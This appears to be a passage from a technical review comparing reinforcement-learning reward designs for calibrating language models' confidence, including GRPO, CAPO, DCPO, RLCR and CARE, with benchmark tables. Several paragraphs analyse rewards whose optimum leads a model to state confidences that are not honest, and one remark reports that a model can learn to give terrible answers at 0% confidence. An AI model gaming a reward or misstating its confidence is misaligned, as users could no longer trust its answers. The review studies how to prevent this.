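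Xie and colleagues also write in their abstract that GRPO made confidence less reliable, but their results don't show a decline. Averaged over the seven tasks, AUROC went from 0.806 to 0.809 and ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.135, partly because accuracy rose. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how that earlier training affected it.

The sharp jump makes it hard to use a confidence threshold to control when a system looks up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that does so only when confidence is below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of TriviaQA questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so the threshold did control how often the system looked up documents.

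### The same push for every pair of replies

Leaving out the division doesn't solve everything. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, ran GRPO without it, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose throughout training, but sequence probability became steadily worse at separating right replies from wrong ones on the same problem.

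Their explanation compares pairs of replies, one right and one wrong. GRPO's update is equivalent to widening the gap in average log-probability between the two, weighting every pair equally. Suppose there are two pairs. In one outcome, the right reply leads by 3 in the first pair and trails by 1 in the second, for an average lead of 1. In another, it leads by 0.5 in both. GRPO's objective scores the first outcome higher because the average lead is larger, even though half of the pairs are in the wrong order. A model can therefore keep improving on the objective by becoming more confident in replies it already ranks correctly.

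This proves only that GRPO doesn't guarantee better ranking. The evidence that ranking gets worse comes from the training runs.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CAPO, keeps the correctness reward and changes the advantage. Each pair of a right and a wrong reply contributes an amount that depends on the current gap between them, measured in units of an adjustable temperature. A pair contributes 0.12 if the right reply leads by 2 and 0.88 if it trails by 2, so the update concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. A right reply's advantage is the sum of its contributions against all the wrong replies in the group, and a wrong reply's advantage is the negative of its sum against the right replies.

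CAPO also ignores right replies to which the original model assigns very low probability and wrong replies to which it assigns very high probability. It treats the first kind as likely lucky guesses and the second as likely near-misses. Ignoring the second kind is plausible in mathematics, where one slip can spoil a good solution. On a factual question, however, a wrong answer with very high probability may be a falsehood the model has learned, which is the error a developer would most want to correct.

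Wang and colleagues report that, on six mathematics benchmarks, CAPO improved ranking by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. CAPO compares only replies to the same question, so it gives no direct signal that an answer to one question deserves more confidence than an answer to another. Users need that comparison to decide which answers to trust.

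### Too few honest replies to reinforce

GRPO can make a reply more likely only if the model sometimes writes it. BARREL ran into this limit with refusals, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, reports the same problem with confidence. The study covers multiple-choice questions and content moderation, and it measures confidence as the probability of the token that states the final choice.

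Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models before training them. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the replies gave the final choice a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was correct. Even a reward for calibration would have had almost no variation in confidence to select from. They suggest the familiar explanation that the reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it.

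GRPO therefore improved calibration only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% and lowered its ECE from 0.17 to 0.15. Supervised training reached 81.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.06. But the supervised model answered without reasoning first, so its token probability could still reflect uncertainty that a chain of thought would have hidden. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

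Yaldiz and colleagues work around the lack of samples by adding a term that adjusts the probability of the decision token directly. They report ECE reductions of up to 9 percentage points with accuracy close to ordinary GRPO's. The approach suits tasks with a short list of options. A free-form factual answer has no single decision token, although a follow-up "Yes" or "No" could serve as one.

A stated confidence is easier to vary, since a model can write 30% in one reply and 80% in the next, but models use few distinct numbers. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) found that a correctness-trained model stated only four different confidences over 1,000 mathematics problems, and that RLCR's model kept to round values such as 0.8 and 0.9. Squared error gives models little reason to be more precise, because rounding a confidence to the nearest tenth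 lowers expected reward by at most 0.05² = 0.0025, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR uses one reward to train both the answer and the confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that these two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. If the model states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making right answers more common also raises its average confidence, but calibration requires that average to fall. They show that, for an overconfident model, the product of the two gradients has the opposite sign to the covariance between correctness and confidence, so it is negative whenever the model's stated confidence is at all informative. For an underconfident model, the sign flips, and training for one goal also helps with the other.

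The first half of this argument also explains how a reward that ignores confidence can raise it. If a model tends to state high confidence when its answers are right, rewarding those answers also reinforces the high confidence. This can't fully explain the results for Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model, which stated no confidence during training. Any effect of training on its confidence had to come through parameters used to produce both the answer and the confidence.

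The second half is less convincing because it treats the model's accuracy as fixed, when training raises it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 80% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 68%, which is 28 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and the stated confidences stay the same, average confidence rises to 70%, but the gap shrinks to 20 points. In general, replacing wrong answers with right ones raises accuracy at least as much as average confidence, because two stated confidences can't differ by more than 100 points. Under a squared-error loss on the overall gap, the conflict therefore disappears once the change in accuracy is included.

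A conflict could still arise in another way, because RLCR pushes only weakly towards right answers when the stated confidence is low. This would reduce accuracy most on the hardest tests, where Ma and colleagues found a loss.

Their method, DCPO, gives the two goals separate advantages. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The correctness reward updates only the tokens of the first part, and a confidence reward updates only the tokens of the second. The confidence reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed accuracy:

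smoothed accuracy = λ × group's success rate + (1 − λ) × this reply's outcome (1 or 0)

The group's success rate varies less than a single outcome, which should steady the updates. But an absolute gap isn't a proper scoring rule, because the expected gap is smallest when the confidence equals the median of the possible targets, not their average. The table gives the best confidence for a model whose only information is p, assuming the group is large enough for its success rate to equal p.

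| Weight on the group, λ | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With λ = 0.5, for example, the target for B is 0.7 after a right answer and 0.2 after a wrong one. Wrong answers are more common, so 20% is best. Ma and colleagues' guarantee of honest confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they trained with.

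The model is Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on five sets of competition problems. In the first GRPO column, confidence comes from token probabilities. In the second, the model writes its confidence, as it does under RLCR and DCPO.

| Test | GRPO, token probability | GRPO, stated | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 90.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 41.6 |
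| AIME 2025 accuracy | 29.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| Average accuracy, five sets | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| Average ECE, five sets | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

DCPO's average accuracy was 4.3 points higher than RLCR's, and its ECE was slightly better. It also ranked answers much better on the hardest problems, with an AUROC of 0.95 on AIME 2025 compared with RLCR's 0.62. The evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy is weaker. Its average accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than that of the GRPO model that also states a confidence. RLCR did better on three of the five sets and worse only on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, so its 7-point loss on AIME 2024 is about two problems. In Damani and colleagues' own results, RLCR's accuracy was within a point of the correctness-only reward's on HotpotQA and easier mathematics. The loss, if real, seems to be confined to very hard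 questions.

In the most direct test of separation, Ma and colleagues trained both parts of the reply on a combined signal. Average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.26, which supports keeping the advantages separate, whatever the reason. Changing only the confidence target, from the smoothed accuracy to each reply's own outcome, also lowered accuracy, to 58.7%, even though the confidence reward isn't applied directly to the reasoning tokens. Either the confidence updates affected the reasoning through the parameters they share, or chance differences between runs are as large as two points.

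The two extreme values of λ also show that a reward's optimum poorly predicts the trained result. Using only the group's success rate gives nearly the right optimum, and on MATH-500 it gave the better ECE, 0.04 compared with 0.07 for using only the reply's outcome. On AIME 2025, however, it gave the worse ECE, 0.43 compared with 0.14.

### Rewarding the order of answers across questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, is meant for a user who will accept, say, 5% errors and wants as many answers as possible within that limit. The share of questions the system can then answer is its *coverage*. Coverage depends on whether the most confident answers are the most reliable, not on the exact confidence values, so CARE doesn't require each confidence to match a probability.

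During training, CARE pools several hundred recent replies to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of seven error limits from 0% to 25%, it finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within that limit. A right answer gets a positive reward above the threshold and a negative one below it, and a wrong answer gets the reverse. The size of the reward is the squared distance from the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a right answer at 0.7 earns 0.04 and one at 0.3 loses 0.04. Two other rewards encourage the model to spread its confidences out and avoid repeating numbers. The total also includes rewards for correctness and format, and RLCR's squared-error term.

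With the threshold reward alone, an ideal learner would state 100% on A and 0% on B and C instead of its honest confidence in each. One reply hardly moves a threshold that depends on hundreds, so its expected reward is (2p − 1) times a quantity that always rises with c. The rewards for variety prevent these extremes. If the confidences have to be spread out, the total reward is highest when the answers most likely to be right get the highest numbers, so A comes first, B second and C third.

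Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and compared it with the models Damani and colleagues had published. Before calculating ECE, they used 500 labelled training questions to rescale each model's confidences, which doesn't change the order of the confidences. They used a language model to judge the answers to factual questions. The resulting accuracy figures are much higher than those Damani and colleagues report for the same models, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

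| Test and reward | Accuracy | Coverage at 5% errors | Coverage at 10% errors | AUROC | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness-only | 87.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 86.1 | 34.7 | 87.5 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA, CARE | 87.6 | 74.7 | 93.5 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Six other sets, correctness-only | 53.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Six other sets, RLCR | 56.2 | 12.3 | 26.9 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
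| Six other sets, CARE | 58.0 | 23.6 | 33.1 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

CARE more than doubled RLCR's coverage on HotpotQA at the 5% error limit, but at 10% it gained only 6 points, and AUROC rose by just 0.02. Round confidence values explain much of this difference. If a model states 90% confidence on half of its answers and 6% of those are wrong, a user with a 5% limit has to reject all of them. Finer confidence values let the user accept some of them. After training on mathematics, ranking improved much more, with AUROC on mathematics tests rising from 0.68 to 0.84.

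The squared-error term contributed little in the ablations, which used the mathematics setting. Coverage is measured at a 5% error rate. The last column is the average error rate among accepted answers as the system goes from accepting only the answer it is most confident in to accepting all of them, so lower is better.

| Version | Accuracy | Coverage | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 73.1 | 42.4 | 12.5 |
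| Without squared error | 73.9 | 40.3 | 12.1 |
| Without threshold rewards | 72.4 | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| Without the reward for spreading out | 73.2 | 20.1 | 14.7 |

RLCR, ConfTuner and their relatives rely on squared error to make confidence useful, but CARE suggests that a reward whose optimum isn't honest can still produce good ranking, with a simple rescaling afterwards to turn the ranks into probabilities. However, the ablation measured only ranking and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the stated numbers became less honest without the squared-error term. The rescaling also worked poorly on unfamiliar data, where ECE stayed at 0.27. A developer with labelled examples of the questions users will ask may be able to do without squared error, but users who have to take "70%" at face value still need a model trained with a reward for calibrated confidence.

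CARE's thresholds also have to come from the current model's replies. Coverage of mathematics problems at 5% errors was zero with a pool of 10,000 replies that included many from earlier versions of the model, and with a pool of only the 32 replies to a single question. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also warn that giving the confidence rewards too much weight can teach a model to write terrible answers with 0% confidence.

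### Comparing the families directly

These studies only partially compare the reward families. Ma and colleagues tested both C²GSPG, which adjusts the training objective using sequence probability, and RLCR, which uses squared error. Averaged over their five mathematics sets, C²GSPG was slightly more accurate than RLCR (57.6% against 56.5%) and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.75. Its ECE was worse, at 0.23 against 0.14, which is unsurprising because the probability of a sequence is not the probability that its answer is right.

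On factual questions, Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared the correctness-only reward with several squared-error and ranking rewards, using the same model and training data. Their version of Wu and colleagues' reward, which gives extra weight to very low and very high thresholds, had the highest accuracy on the six other sets (63.4%) but the lowest on HotpotQA (81.9%). Both comparisons leave out KL-based rewards and rewards for refusing, so they can't be used to rank all the families. Both also concern open models. Xie and colleagues work at Amazon's Alexa AI group, but their paper doesn't say whether Amazon trains its own models this way.
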